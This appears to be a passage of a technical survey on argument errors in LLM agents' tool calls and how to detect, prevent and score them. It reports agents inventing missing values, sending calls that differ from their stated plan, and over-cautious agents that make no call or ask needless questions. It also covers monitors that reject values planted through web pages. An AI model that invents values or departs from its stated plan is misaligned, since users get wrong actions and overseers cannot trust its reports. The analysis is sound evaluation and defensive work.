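| Change | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Plus | ToolLLaMA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value removed from request | 58.2 | 51.3 | 41.7 | 55.2 |
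| Last value removed from request | 58.8 | 50.5 | 44.3 | 55.2 |
| Wrong data types declared | 46.0 | 49.0 | 14.2 | 37.8 |
| Descriptions from unrelated tools | 27.8 | 26.0 | 11.7 | 18.7 |
| Distracting information in request | 20.7 | 19.5 | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| Field names in camel case | 19.0 | 20.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Field names with underscores | 18.8 | 19.3 | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| Broken JSON in results | 19.2 | 13.5 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

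Declaring the wrong data types also caused a specification mismatch in 20.5% to 24.0% of runs, whereas no other change did so in more than 7.3%. Hallucinated names stayed below 4% for every model and change. Xiong and colleagues conclude that hallucinated names come mainly from the models' limitations and the other failures mainly from problems with the inputs.

### What the changes can and cannot explain

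The deviation rates for rewritten field names are too high to be caused by the rewriting. `bookingId` and `booking_id` mean the same thing, yet about 19% of the runs by the two GPT models deviated after either change. When a task needs only one call, the tool's result arrives after the agent has written its arguments, so changing the result can't have affected them. Most likely, these models would have chosen different values in about a fifth of the runs anyway. The published results don't include unchanged reruns, which would have measured this directly.

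Some of the variation may be harmless, because the values were compared with those from a single earlier run, and a task can have several acceptable values. The researchers also measured how closely each deviating value resembled the original text. For the GPT models, only 15% to 18% of the deviations after the two harmless changes were near matches. But this measure compares wording, so `US` and `United States` would count as different.

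Each model's average task deviation rate under the two harmless changes can serve as a rough baseline. Removing a value from the request still raised the rate 31 to 54 percentage points above that baseline, so the effect is clearly real. Declaring the wrong types added 27 to 37 points for three of the models, but only 6 for Qwen2.5-Plus. Distracting information added less than 4 points for any model, and GPT-4o-mini's rate was slightly below its baseline.

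The large effect of removing a value is harder to interpret. The agent no longer has the value, but the researchers still compare its call with one that includes it. If a customer doesn't say how to refund booking B-204, the agent should ask, but the test was single-turn, so the user couldn't answer. Some agents recovered the value by calling another tool. In other cases the deletion lost nothing, as when "Japanese language (ja)" became "Japanese language". Xiong and colleagues report that the models often made up the removed value, but the 42% to 59% rate doesn't apply to tasks where the agent has what it needs or can ask for it.

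Part of the 20% to 24% measured for wrong types reflects how faithfully agents follow bad documentation. If the documentation declares a number as a string and the agent sends a string, the test counts a mismatch because the original run used a number.

The evidence doesn't establish that hallucinated names are an inherent limitation of the models. None of the 15 changes altered the parameter names in the documentation, the input most likely to affect which names a model uses. When Liu and colleagues merged several tools into one, some models kept calling the old tool names, so changing a declaration can cause hallucinated names. In one of the Butterfly study's examples, the user asked for threads from "page number 5" and the agent invented a `page_size` parameter with the value 5. The user's wording may have contributed to the error.

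The study also provides little evidence about copying values from earlier results. Adding a prefix to every identifier should have changed any later call that copied one exactly, but the deviation rate moved less than two points from each model's baseline. Either few calls reused an identifier, or the agents removed the prefix.

Apart from its effect on wrong types, the documentation most clearly affected omissions. Without descriptions of the required parameters, ToolLLaMA left out needed information in 22.2% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 15.3%, compared with about 1% and 5% after the harmless changes. All four models date from 2022 to 2024, so these rates are poor estimates for current agents.

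### Are values the weak point?

*Agent Seer* seems to offer newer evidence that values are harder to get right than tool choices. Of its 391 scored records, 98% had perfect scores for whether to use a tool and 77% for which tool to use, but only 42% for the arguments. Inaccurate values were the main fault in 223 records, about five times as many as the next most common fault.

But these calls come from *Agent Seer*, a system that writes test scenarios, not from an agent under test. Given the declarations for a set of tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite invents a user's task, the calls that would complete it and the results that the tools would return. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judges the calls. The 42% therefore applies to reference actions that a small model wrote for tasks it made up, in one of seven sets of tools. The mistakes would matter for anyone who used these calls to score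 an agent.

The results still suggest which tools make values hard to get right. The worst arguments were for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Its tools averaged 11.2 parameters each, 95% of them optional. Seven of the tools had a parameter called `ref`, which meant the starting point in one, the version to compare against in another, and the object to display in a third. With Redis, a data store, the model often saved a value correctly but left out the optional expiry time, even when the scenario implied that the value should expire. Across 222 tools, those with more parameters had somewhat lower scores (correlation −0.29).

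Karumuri and colleagues repeated the scoring with Qwen3.5-122B, a judge from another company, and inaccurate values were again by far the most common argument fault. Neither judge could run the tools, and the researchers did not compare the scores with human judgments.

Yagubyan found that repeated runs agreed less on arguments than on tools, but also found evidence against treating argument values as the main problem. Where a model's tool sequences were most consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they were less consistent. Agreement on arguments had no comparable relationship with success. Vague requests lowered argument agreement from 0.72 to 0.52, while differences between models were not statistically significant. A developer who wants more predictable arguments may therefore gain more from clearer requests than from a different model.

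Yagubyan's correctness check could have missed some bad parameters because it only looked for a few expected patterns in the key arguments. For the request "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", it accepted any call to the calendar tool, so a call for the wrong day would have passed.

The biomedical test allows a more direct comparison, and it shows that the more common error depends on the model. On 1,645 complete requests, Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning failed to call the right tool 36 times and called the right tool but mishandled a stated or required value another 75 times. For Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning, the counts were 123 and 42. These counts exclude invented settings, which would add to the value errors if they changed the result.

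### Look it up, use a default or ask

When the request lacks a value, the agent has several legitimate options. *UniACE* instructs its model judge to distinguish among asking for the missing information, inferring it correctly from context, explaining why the agent can't continue, and proceeding blindly. Setting a limit of 5 because the user asked for the "top 5" is an acceptable inference. In *RealControlBench* (2026), the agent should ask when the right tool is available but a required argument is missing, and decline when no tool fits.

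An agent should usually look up a value when another tool can supply it reliably. If the customer doesn't know the booking number, the travel agent can search for it. A default makes sense when the tool documents one and a wrong choice is easy to fix, as with the number of search results. The agent should ask when only the user knows the answer and a mistake would be serious.

The refund method in `cancel_booking` shows how to weigh these options. Suppose the customer hasn't said where the money should go, and past cases suggest a 90% chance that they want it on their card. A wrong refund costs €20 to correct, and asking the customer costs €1 in time and annoyance. Checking the customer's profile costs €0.05. The profile contains a reliable preference in 60% of cases, and in the other 40% the agent has to ask.

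| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Send `card` without asking | 0.10 × €20 = €2.00 |
| Ask | €1.00 |
| Check the profile, then ask if necessary | €0.05 + 0.40 × €1 = €0.45 |

The agent should check the profile first. If it can't, it should guess only when the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of a question:

```
(1 − p) × cost of a wrong value < cost of asking

p = probability that the guess is right
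```

With these numbers, *p* has to be above 0.95. If staff could correct a wrong refund for €5, the threshold would fall to 0.80, and sending `card` would be cheaper than asking.

The calculation is only as accurate as the agent's estimate of *p*. An agent that is 98% sure when it should be 90% sure will calculate the expected cost of guessing as €0.40 and send `card`, although the true expected cost is €2.00.

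*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) takes a related approach, based on how much the agent can expect to learn from the answer to a clarifying question. Information gain alone doesn't measure how serious a wrong guess would be, so a developer still has to account for that separately. An agent with a 90% chance of guessing correctly between two options has the same uncertainty (0.47 bits) whether the options are refund methods or email greetings.

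### How often models guess

Unclear requests often lack key information. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 tools. Of the requests with a problem, 56.0% lacked key information. The researchers then built NoisyToolBench, a benchmark of deliberately flawed requests, each annotated with the question the agent should ask. They tested models with an ordinary prompt and with one that told the models to check for missing details and ask before making a call.

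The table gives the results for requests with missing information. Each cell shows the rate with the ordinary prompt, then the rate with the instruction to ask.

| Model | Asked the expected question | Made the correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% / 94% | 48% / 62% |
| GPT-4o | 52% / 90% | 48% / 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% / 54% | 26% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% / 80% | 22% / 52% |
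| o3-mini | 0% / 78% | 16% / 54% |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, almost never asked unless the prompt told them to. They could evidently recognise the gap, since changing the prompt made them ask about it in most cases. But asking the right question didn't guarantee the right call. GPT-4 Turbo asked in 94% of cases but made the correct calls in only 62%.

These models are old, but the problem persists in newer ones. Tzanis and Klontzas gave each of their nine models 174 requests that lacked a required value. With reasoning off, the models made up the value in 12 to 108 cases (7% to 62%), and with reasoning on, in 0 to 54 cases (0% to 31%). Reasoning reduced guessing for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Muse Glimmer, made up 33 values with reasoning on and 19 with reasoning at its lowest setting.

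Gemma 4 E4B and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B never guessed missing values, but with reasoning on they also made no call for 24.3% and 36.5% of complete requests, respectively. They may have been reluctant to call any tool, rather than better at recognising missing information.

The study also reports that the models handled at most 5.7% of the incomplete requests correctly. To count as correct, a model had to call the right tool and leave the missing parameter empty. The figure is misleading because a model got no credit for asking the user for the value in ordinary text, which is what a good agent would do.

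Proprietary models also differ widely in how often they ask the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three of them underspecified office tasks and a tool for asking questions, with 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Agents that didn't ask could sometimes find the answer in the company's files, but when it wasn't there, they could only guess.

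A model can notice that values are missing and still not ask for them, as Qwen3-8B did in the study by Lu and colleagues.

### Asking without asking too much

Training an agent to ask can make it too cautious. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) is a benchmark in which a model has to choose between calling a tool, asking for more information, saying it can't help, and answering directly. Several models asked for a missing value more than half the time, but still often made the call with an invented one.

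The researchers then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on examples of all the correct choices. Its accuracy on the benchmark rose from 47.8% to 67.8%, but its accuracy on ordinary tool calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. Training on pairs of better and worse responses produced higher scores on both, 69.1% on the benchmark and 54.0% on ordinary calls. For a model twice the size, the second method raised the benchmark score from 49.1% to 70.0% without any loss on ordinary calls.

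A high rate of asking is therefore a poor measure on its own. NoisyToolBench contains only flawed requests, so an agent that questioned every request could still do well on it. Wang and colleagues count redundant questions separately to detect this behavior. GPT-4o asked an average of 0.62 redundant questions per task with missing information, while Gemini 1.5 Flash asked 5.34 with a method that explores several possible solutions. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training agents to ask useful questions. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including clear ones. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how well they judged when to ask.

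*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that agents' performance on vague programming tasks often levelled off or declined as they asked more questions. The paper's own model, trained to favour questions that were relevant to the task and that the user was likely to be able to answer, matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

An agent can also save the user time by combining its questions. In one run from *AM-Bench* (2026), an agent had to filter bank transactions without knowing which company to look for. In a single message, it asked for the company, the output location and the preferred format. When the same model received the full instructions, it finished the task without asking any questions.

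An agent may also ask too late, after it has acted on a guess. In sessions where the models asked questions, the first came on average 43% of the way through the run for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The travel agent needs to ask about the refund method before it calls `cancel_booking`, because once it has issued a voucher, the customer's answer can only tell it what to undo.

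## Checking and repairing a call before it runs

A wrong call does no harm until the software runs it. Before then, a program can validate the call, compare it with other data, show it to a second model or ask the user. The table lists these checks roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most, with the errors each can detect.

| Check | Cost | Malformed action | Plan–action disconnect | Bad parameter |
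|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser and schema validator | no model request | all, if it enforces the whole schema | only if the call is also malformed | none |
| Rules about the current state | a database lookup | none | only if the call breaks a rule | values that break a rule |
| Tracing values to a source | a text search | none | only if a value has no source | many invented values |
| Error checklist in the prompt | longer prompts, a second request | many | few | some |
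| Token probabilities, activations | little, but needs access to the model | some | unclear | some |
| Resampling | several extra generations | those that vary between samples | those that vary | those that vary |
| Reviewer model | at least one request | most | if it sees the plan | if it can work out the right value |
| User confirmation | the user's time | none | if the user sees the call itself | if the user notices |

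### Validating the form

A validator catches the malformed calls that constrained decoding hasn't prevented. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (Zhe, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a validator called the Schema Gate in front of every tool. It rejects a call if a required field is missing, or if a value has the wrong type or is not on the permitted list. It deletes any top-level field that the schema does not declare and lets the rest of the call through.

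Chen and colleagues' validator would reject a cancellation with the extra field `reason` but accept `credit card` as a refund method. The Schema Gate would trim the extra field instead of rejecting the call.

Trimming saves a retry when the extra field is harmless, but it can also hide an error. Suppose the travel agent calls `find_bookings` with `"city": "Rome"`, but the parameter is called `destination`. The gate deletes `city`, which turns the malformed call into a valid one with a missing value, and the search runs without a filter.

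Chen and colleagues use their validator to narrow the choice of tools. Their system sorts 20 tools into up to six groups and has the model attempt a call with each group. It discards the invalid attempts, shows the model only the tools from the valid ones, and asks for a final call. Qwen2.5-3B scored 64.77% on BFCL this way. Without the validator it scored 52.24%, slightly less than the 53.54% it scored when shown all 20 tools, so the extra attempts helped only when the validator was used.

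Removing the final request cut the score to 5.26%, probably because the system was left with several valid calls and no way to choose among them. The drop is not evidence about retrying after an error, because the model never sees an error message in this system.

### Rules about the current state

A developer can write rules that a schema cannot express. Before running `cancel_booking`, the program can check that the booking exists, is still active and belongs to the logged-in customer, and that the date is today or later. These rules prevent the cancellation of another customer's `B-240`, as would a schema that lists only the customer's own bookings, but neither can determine which of the customer's bookings to cancel or where the refund should go.

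Rules can also cover who supplied a value. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), every value carries a tag with its sources, a trust level and any conditions still to be met. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps all the sources and conditions and takes the lower of the two trust levels. A monitor checks each argument against the requirements for that argument's role. The travel company could require that a bank account number for refunds come from the customer. A number planted in a hotel's web page would then fail the check even if it were well formed.

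### Tracing where a value came from

The same bookkeeping can catch invented values. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) use simple text matching to sort argument values by source. A value may appear in the part of the conversation that a reviewer sees, or only in a part that the software has cut to save space. It may match the conversation after a change of format, as when `2026-12-05` stands for "5 December 2026", or it may be a default from the schema. A value that fits none of these categories has no source.

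When a value has no source, the call deserves a closer check, but the missing source is a poor reason to block it. In FinTrace, one of the study's three benchmarks, only 45% of values without a source were correct, compared with 97.5% of those in plain view. However, the researchers built FinTrace with one altered call for every correct one. If only 3% of calls were wrong, and the errors were of the same kind, the benchmark's figures imply that 93% to 96% of values without a source would be correct.

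A value can have a source and still be wrong. If a search returned both B-204 and B-240, tracing finds a source for whichever one the agent uses. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values that appeared in the full history and showed four model judges the passages containing them. Three of the judges accepted between 28 and 49 of the values, while the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted two.

*TraceCompiler* (2026), a method for turning recorded runs into fixed workflows, applies a stricter test. It links an argument to an earlier result only if the value appears in that result, the types fit, no other source could explain the value, and a search for counterexamples finds none. If another source is plausible, it marks the link as suspected. If the records don't clearly identify an irreversible action, it produces no executable workflow.

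### Error checklists

Instead of checking a call with a program, a developer can give the model a list of common mistakes and have it check itself. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, call their version HiTEC. It has two parts:

- A global checklist of eight errors goes into the first prompt. They are a wrong tool name, a missing parameter, a wrong type, an empty value, a redundant parameter, an invalid output format, redundant information and a wrong number of tools.
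- A local checklist covers one tool. For each error it gives a sample request, a faulty call, an error message and a note on how to correct it. A model writes these examples from the tool's description, without running the tool.

The model first writes a call, then rewrites it after receiving the local checklist. Cui and colleagues scored the tool names and parameters against the correct ones using F1, which falls when the model leaves something out or adds something wrong. Llama3-8B's average F1 across five datasets rose from 48.29 to 65.52, Llama3.1-8B's from 64.67 to 66.42, and GPT-4-Turbo's from 77.86 to 79.12.

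Llama3-8B, which had the most trouble producing a readable call, gained the most. Its format errors fell sharply, and on one dataset the global checklist alone raised its score from 24.86 to 52.39. The second round added only three more points. On the same dataset, the full method raised GPT-4-Turbo's score by 1.2 points but roughly quadrupled its cost, from $0.0078 to $0.0302 per request.

Chen and colleagues tested HiTEC on three Qwen2.5 models and found smaller effects. With the benchmarks' own tool lists, HiTEC added 1.3 to 2.5 points. With 20 tools to choose from, it added 4.8 points for the smallest model and slightly lowered the scores of the other two. A validator would catch most of the eight errors with almost no computation. The global checklist doesn't include plausible but wrong values such as `B-240`.

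### Disagreement between samples

If an agent's error came from chance in sampling, sampling the call again will usually reveal it. Suppose the agent should write `card` and does so 90% of the time, but writes `voucher` the other 10%. The software draws two more calls from the same point and flags the original unless all three match. If the agent wrote `voucher`, the check misses the error only when both new draws are also `voucher`, which happens 1% of the time. But the check also flags 19% of correct `card` calls, because at least one of the new draws is `voucher`.

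If the agent has misunderstood the customer and writes `voucher` 90% of the time, the check flags only 19% of its wrong calls. Resampling finds errors the agent makes occasionally but mostly misses those it makes consistently.

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) tested this check with three samples per request. When the samples disagreed, the call was almost always wrong (a precision of 0.99 to 1.0). The check caught 79% of the errors by GPT-OSS-20B, 73% by Llama-3.1-8B and 45% by Qwen-7B. The requests were for calculations, such as loan payments and body mass index, which usually have one correct call. The check would raise many more false alarms for an agent that writes search queries or emails, since Yagubyan found that most variation in arguments is harmless.

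Disagreement can also build up over later steps. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, define a score for the point an agent has reached in a task:

```
U = expected value of  d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + ...

dₜ = disagreement at step t between two independent runs:
     0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they conflict, 0.5 if unclear
γ  = a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight
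```

A small network learns to predict *U* from pairs of recorded runs, so it can score a new situation without resampling. If *U* is 0.1, at least 80% of the agent's next actions are equivalent to each other, provided the judgments of equivalence are correct. A high *U* is harder to interpret, because the disagreement may arise several steps later and be unrelated to the current call.

The researchers used the score mainly to train agents to be more consistent, and did not test whether it could flag wrong calls. It would be a poor alarm by itself, because an agent can fail consistently. On one task, training made Qwen2.5-7B's progress less variable while its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125.

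### Token probabilities and activations

Another signal, which takes less compute, is the probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The usual measure is perplexity, which rises as the average log-probability per token falls. Averaging over a whole call can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a call has 40 tokens, 39 of them with probability 0.99 and the word `voucher` with probability 0.10, its perplexity is 1.07. A correct call in which every token has probability 0.93 looks slightly more suspicious, with a perplexity of 1.08.

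Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, compared perplexity with probes that read the model's activations at the last token of a call. They collected 750 calls from each of 18 open-weight models and excluded the least accurate models. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters, little better than chance (0.5), and reached 0.80 for models with 70 billion. Most probes scored above 0.80, and those on the larger models scored about 0.06 higher than those on the smaller ones.

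The probes also detected kinds of error that were not in their training data, with an AUROC above 0.75 for many models. Probes trained to spot wrong values in one dataset did less well on another, peaking at 0.70 to 0.75, so a developer would need labelled calls from the company's own tools.

An AUROC of 0.8 can still mean many false alarms. When Yeats and colleagues set the detection threshold to catch 90% of wrong calls, it also flagged about 34% of correct calls by the 70-billion-parameter models and 50% to 60% by the smaller ones. The wrong calls included syntax and type errors that a validator would catch anyway. In a separate test, wrong values alone were slightly harder to detect.

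Healy and colleagues trained a similar detector on the last layer of three models. It is faster than resampling because it needs no extra samples, but it caught fewer of the errors made by GPT-OSS-20B (53%) and Llama-3.1-8B (61%). It caught more than resampling only for Qwen-7B (62%), where two out of three of its alarms were false. They report that the detector finds more errors than resampling on every model, but that comparison uses averages over correct and wrong calls together.

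Neither study compared calls with the agent's stated plan. If an agent promises a voucher but sends `card`, which is what the customer wanted, the call counts as correct in both studies. The results therefore don't show whether activations reveal a disconnect between plan and action.

### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer model is the most general of the automatic checks because it can read the conversation, the plan and the call together. It has to compare the call with the plan and decide whether the values are right. The comparison is easier, and a program can do it if the agent states its decision in a fixed form, as Wang's poker players did.

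Ma and colleagues found that reviewers tend to accept values stated in their input and reject values they would have to work out. They tested seven models as reviewers of single arguments, setting each model's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct values overall. The models accepted correct default values 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values in plain view, even though the schema they read included the default.

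In a more targeted test, the researchers moved the correct value into an earlier search result with eight entries. When the software cut off the correct entry and left a wrong one visible, all four judges did no better than chance. Given the full history, three of them distinguished correct calls from incorrect ones almost perfectly. Developers often shorten old tool results to save space, so a reviewer that reads the same shortened history as the agent may approve the wrong booking.

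As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose having another model read the full history, without seeing the agent's call, and write down what each argument should be and why. The judge then reads this reference alongside the call. On ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark with long tool results, this raised Qwen3.8-27B's AUROC from 78.9% to 95.1%, while the full history alone raised it only to 85.5%. When the model writing the reference could see the call, it named the call's wrong value as correct up to six times as often as when it couldn't.

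But the judges also followed wrong references. When a wrong value replaced the correct one in the reference, acceptance of correct arguments fell by 15 to 57 points on the two benchmarks with errors from real models. An agent's stated plan could mislead a reviewer in the same way. A reviewer that reads "I'll cancel B-240" just before a call with `B-240` may approve the call because the two agree, even if both are wrong. It is safer to check separately whether the call matches the plan and whether the plan matches the request.

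In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment to test whether review improves the final outcome. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, the software chose at random whether to run it directly or send it to a reviewer, GPT-6 Luna. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Because the choice was random, the researchers could estimate how review affected the outcome for each kind of call.

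In simulated retail support, reviewing GPT-5 nano's order cancellations and item changes made success more likely. The result for payment changes was too uncertain to show whether review helped. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the agent, reviewing read-only calls had almost no effect on average, though reviewing lookups of account details helped. On a simulated phone, the clearest candidate for review was a tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time. Reviewing its calls raised GPT-5 nano's score by 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6).

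This is good evidence that a developer should choose which calls to review. It is weaker evidence about any one tool, because with 49 overlapping groups of calls on the phone benchmark, a few would look significant by chance. The reviewer was also a stronger model than the agents and could rewrite their calls, so part of the benefit may come from using a better model. A reviewer that can rewrite calls can also spoil correct ones, so *Reinforced Agent* (2026), which tests reviewers of GPT-4o's calls, measures both the errors they introduce and those they correct.

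### What happens to 1,000 calls

Even a good reviewer holds up more correct calls than wrong ones when errors are rare. Suppose the travel agent makes 1,000 calls and 3% are wrong, so 30 are wrong and 970 are correct. A reviewer catches 90% of the wrong calls and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct ones:

```
wrong calls caught    = 0.90 × 30  = 27
correct calls held up = 0.05 × 970 ≈ 49
share of alarms that are real = 27 / (27 + 49) ≈ 36%
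```

The reviewer's rates are invented. The other rows below use the detection and false-alarm rates from Yeats et al. and Healy et al., applied to the same 1,000 calls. The false-alarm rate for the smaller models in the third row is 55%, the middle of the reported range.

| Check | Wrong calls caught (of 30) | Correct calls held up (of 970) | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the example | 27 | 49 | 36% |
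| Probe, 70-billion-parameter models | 27 | 330 | 8% |
| Probe, models of about 8 billion | 27 | 534 | 5% |
| Last-layer detector, GPT-OSS-20B | 16 | 29 | 35% |
| Last-layer detector, Qwen-7B | 19 | 233 | 7% |

This is worthwhile only if the alarms cost less than the damage they prevent. By the earlier figures, correcting a wrong refund costs €20 and asking the customer costs €1. If every alarm leads to a question that settles the matter, the reviewer in the example prevents €540 of damage, and its questions cost €76. The probe on the small models prevents the same amount of damage, but its questions cost €561, so the company would do better without it.

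A probe with many false alarms can still serve as a first filter. If the 357 calls flagged on the larger models go to the reviewer instead of the customer, the reviewer passes on about 24 wrong calls and 17 correct ones. The company reviews about a third of its calls and misses six errors instead of three. These figures assume the two checks err independently, which is optimistic because both may fail on the same calls.

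### Asking the user to confirm

If the company can't undo a call, a wrong approval may cost far more than €20, so it makes sense to ask every time. Ma and colleagues advise sending high-stakes calls to a person, or to a check that doesn't rely on the judge, because a mistaken or manipulated reference can mislead the judge. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording where each argument came from, which would also give that person something to check.

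The program should build the confirmation message from the call's arguments. If the agent writes the message, it may ask "Shall I cancel B-204 and refund your card?", get a yes, and then send a call with the refund set to `voucher`. The customer would have approved the plan without seeing that the call differs from it. A message built from the arguments would show "Cancel B-204 (Rome, 12 December). Refund: travel voucher." After the customer agrees, the program should run that exact call without letting the model write it again.

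Asking a customer to confirm calls works badly as a routine check. If only 3% of calls are wrong, a customer who has to approve every search and lookup will say yes 97 times out of 100 and may stop reading the requests.

### Repairing a rejected call

When a check rejects a call before it runs, the call has had no effect, so the agent can safely try again. Whether the second attempt is better depends largely on the error message. "Invalid request" doesn't identify what to fix. A useful message identifies the field, the value received and the values allowed, and states that the tool did not run: "`refund_to` must be `card` or `voucher`, but the call contained `credit card`. The booking has not been cancelled." If the field is missing because the customer never gave the information, the message should tell the agent to ask for it, because an agent that sees only "`refund_to` is required" may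 make up a value.

Zhe and colleagues repair a rejected or failed call in this order:

1. Try a fixed edit that needs no model, such as deleting a field that the tool does not accept.
2. If that fails and the arguments seem to be at fault, send a model the tool's schema, the previous arguments and the error message, and ask for a corrected call.
3. Run the corrected call only if it passes the Schema Gate.
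4. Stop after five repairs in one run, and record any later errors without retrying.

The repairs stay out of the main conversation, so failed attempts don't clutter the text that the agent reads next. The system also limits which tools the model sees at each stage. With it, Qwen2.5-7B solved 49.5% of the tasks on a tool-use benchmark, compared with 12.2% for the better of two standard methods. Success dropped when the researchers removed the repair step, but they didn't measure what share of rejected calls it saved.

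Retries need a limit because repeated attempts are often not independent. Three independent attempts, each with a 60% chance of success, would fix 94% of calls (1 − 0.4³). But Cursor's model sent the same rejected date three times, and more retries would not have helped. A program can stop early when the new call is identical to the previous one.

A repaired call can pass validation and still be wrong. In an example that Zhe and colleagues present as a success, a user wanted comedy films from 2000 to 2019. The agent sent `2000-2019` as the year, and the tool replied that a year must have four digits. The repair model changed the value to `2000`. The tool accepted it, so the software could no longer detect an error, but the user got films from only one of the twenty years.

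The repair prompt makes such results more likely. It requires exactly one call to the same tool, forbids any other text and leaves out the user's request. The model therefore can't split the search into twenty calls, switch to a more suitable tool or ask the customer for a missing refund method. A safer prompt would let the model say that it can't repair the call and hand the problem back to the agent, which can still ask the customer.

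## Scoring tool calls against a reference

Most tool-use benchmarks score an agent against an annotated reference action. They may compare the text of the call, its parsed arguments, the tool's reply or the database at the end of the task, so the same run can pass under one comparison and fail under another.

### Five attempts under six rules

For the customer who wants booking B-204 cancelled, the reference action contains `B-204`, `card` and `2026-12-05`. Suppose five agents attempt the task:

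- Extra field: the agent sends the right values plus an undeclared `"reason": "illness"`. The software deletes the field and runs the call.
- Other date format: the agent writes `5 December 2026`, which the tool happens to understand.
- Wrong booking: the agent cancels `B-240` and stops.
- Wrong booking, undone: the agent cancels `B-240`, notices, restores it with another tool and then cancels B-204.
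- Missing brace: the call can't be parsed, and the agent gives up.

Six scoring rules are in common use:

- Exact match requires the same tool name and identical arguments.
- Value lists give the acceptable values for each argument. Here the annotator has listed both date formats.
- Staged scoring parses the call, checks it against the schema and then has a model judge compare the values.
- Result comparison runs the call and compares the tool's reply with the reply to the reference action.
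- Final-state comparison checks the database after the agent has finished.
- Execution rate counts the calls that run without an error.

The table shows the verdicts. For the undone mistake, the rules that score a single call look at the cancellation of B-240.

| Attempt | Exact match | Value lists | Staged scoring | Result comparison | Final state | Execution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
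| Extra field | fail | fail | fail (structure) | pass | pass | pass |
| Other date format | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Wrong booking | fail | fail | fail (value) | fail | fail | pass |
| Wrong booking, undone | fail | fail | fail (value) | fail | pass | pass |
| Missing brace | fail | fail | fail (syntax) | fail | fail | fail |

The pass rate ranges from 0% under exact match to 80% under execution rate. Execution rate is the most misleading because it counts cancelling a stranger's booking as a success. Result comparison would also count this as a success if the tool returned "success" without naming the booking.

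None of the six rules uses the stated plan, so none can detect a reasoning gap. Dong and colleagues' ground-truth alignment is unusual because it also scores the reasoning against the reference action.

### Value lists in the Berkeley leaderboard

The best-known benchmark with value lists is BFCL, described in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Its program turns each call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments and their values. It then checks that the name matches, every required argument is present, no argument is undeclared, and each value has the right type and appears on the annotator's list. The method works for thousands of functions because it doesn't have to run them. It also gives the same output the same score every time, and *Notation Matters* (2026) calls BFCL the most reproducible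 of the four benchmarks it uses. For another part of BFCL, the program runs the calls and compares the responses, according to *HyFunc* (2026).

Value lists are weak because the annotator has to foresee every valid alternative. For *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) studied the calls that BFCL's matcher rejected, because they needed correct scores to train a program that picks the cheapest suitable model for each request. The matcher had rejected a book search because two keywords were in a different order from the reference. It also rejected a call that left out `page=0`, although the tool's description gives 0 as the default, and a call whose birth date lacked the final `Z` that marks a time zone. When a parameter had the standard JSON Schema type `object`, the matcher crashed and marked the call wrong, even if the call was identical to the reference.

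Agarwal and colleagues wrote a more tolerant checker and scored the same GPT-5.3-chat outputs with both programs:

| Dataset | Entries | BFCL's matcher | Tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 2,351 | 84.13% | 86.73% |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.73% | 86.49% |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 43.99% | 88.46% |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.35% | 82.32% |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0.00% | 53.16% |

On BFCL, the choice of checker changes the score by less than three points. The large errors appear when someone applies the matcher to data it wasn't built for. The tolerant checker probably accepts some wrong calls, since it passes a string of several words if a small language model rates it as similar enough to the reference. For example, it could accept the wrong hotel if the two hotels have very similar names.

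Other benchmarks handle wording differently. *CONFETTI* (2025) gives partial credit for text values. This avoids a sharp cut-off, but a partial score doesn't show whether the call would have worked. *RGFC* (2026) looks for each value in the user's request, and warns that its overlap measure can penalise valid paraphrases. *UniACE* gives BFCL's rules to a model judge and tells it to tolerate some confusion between strings and integers, so the judge can pass a call that the schema forbids.

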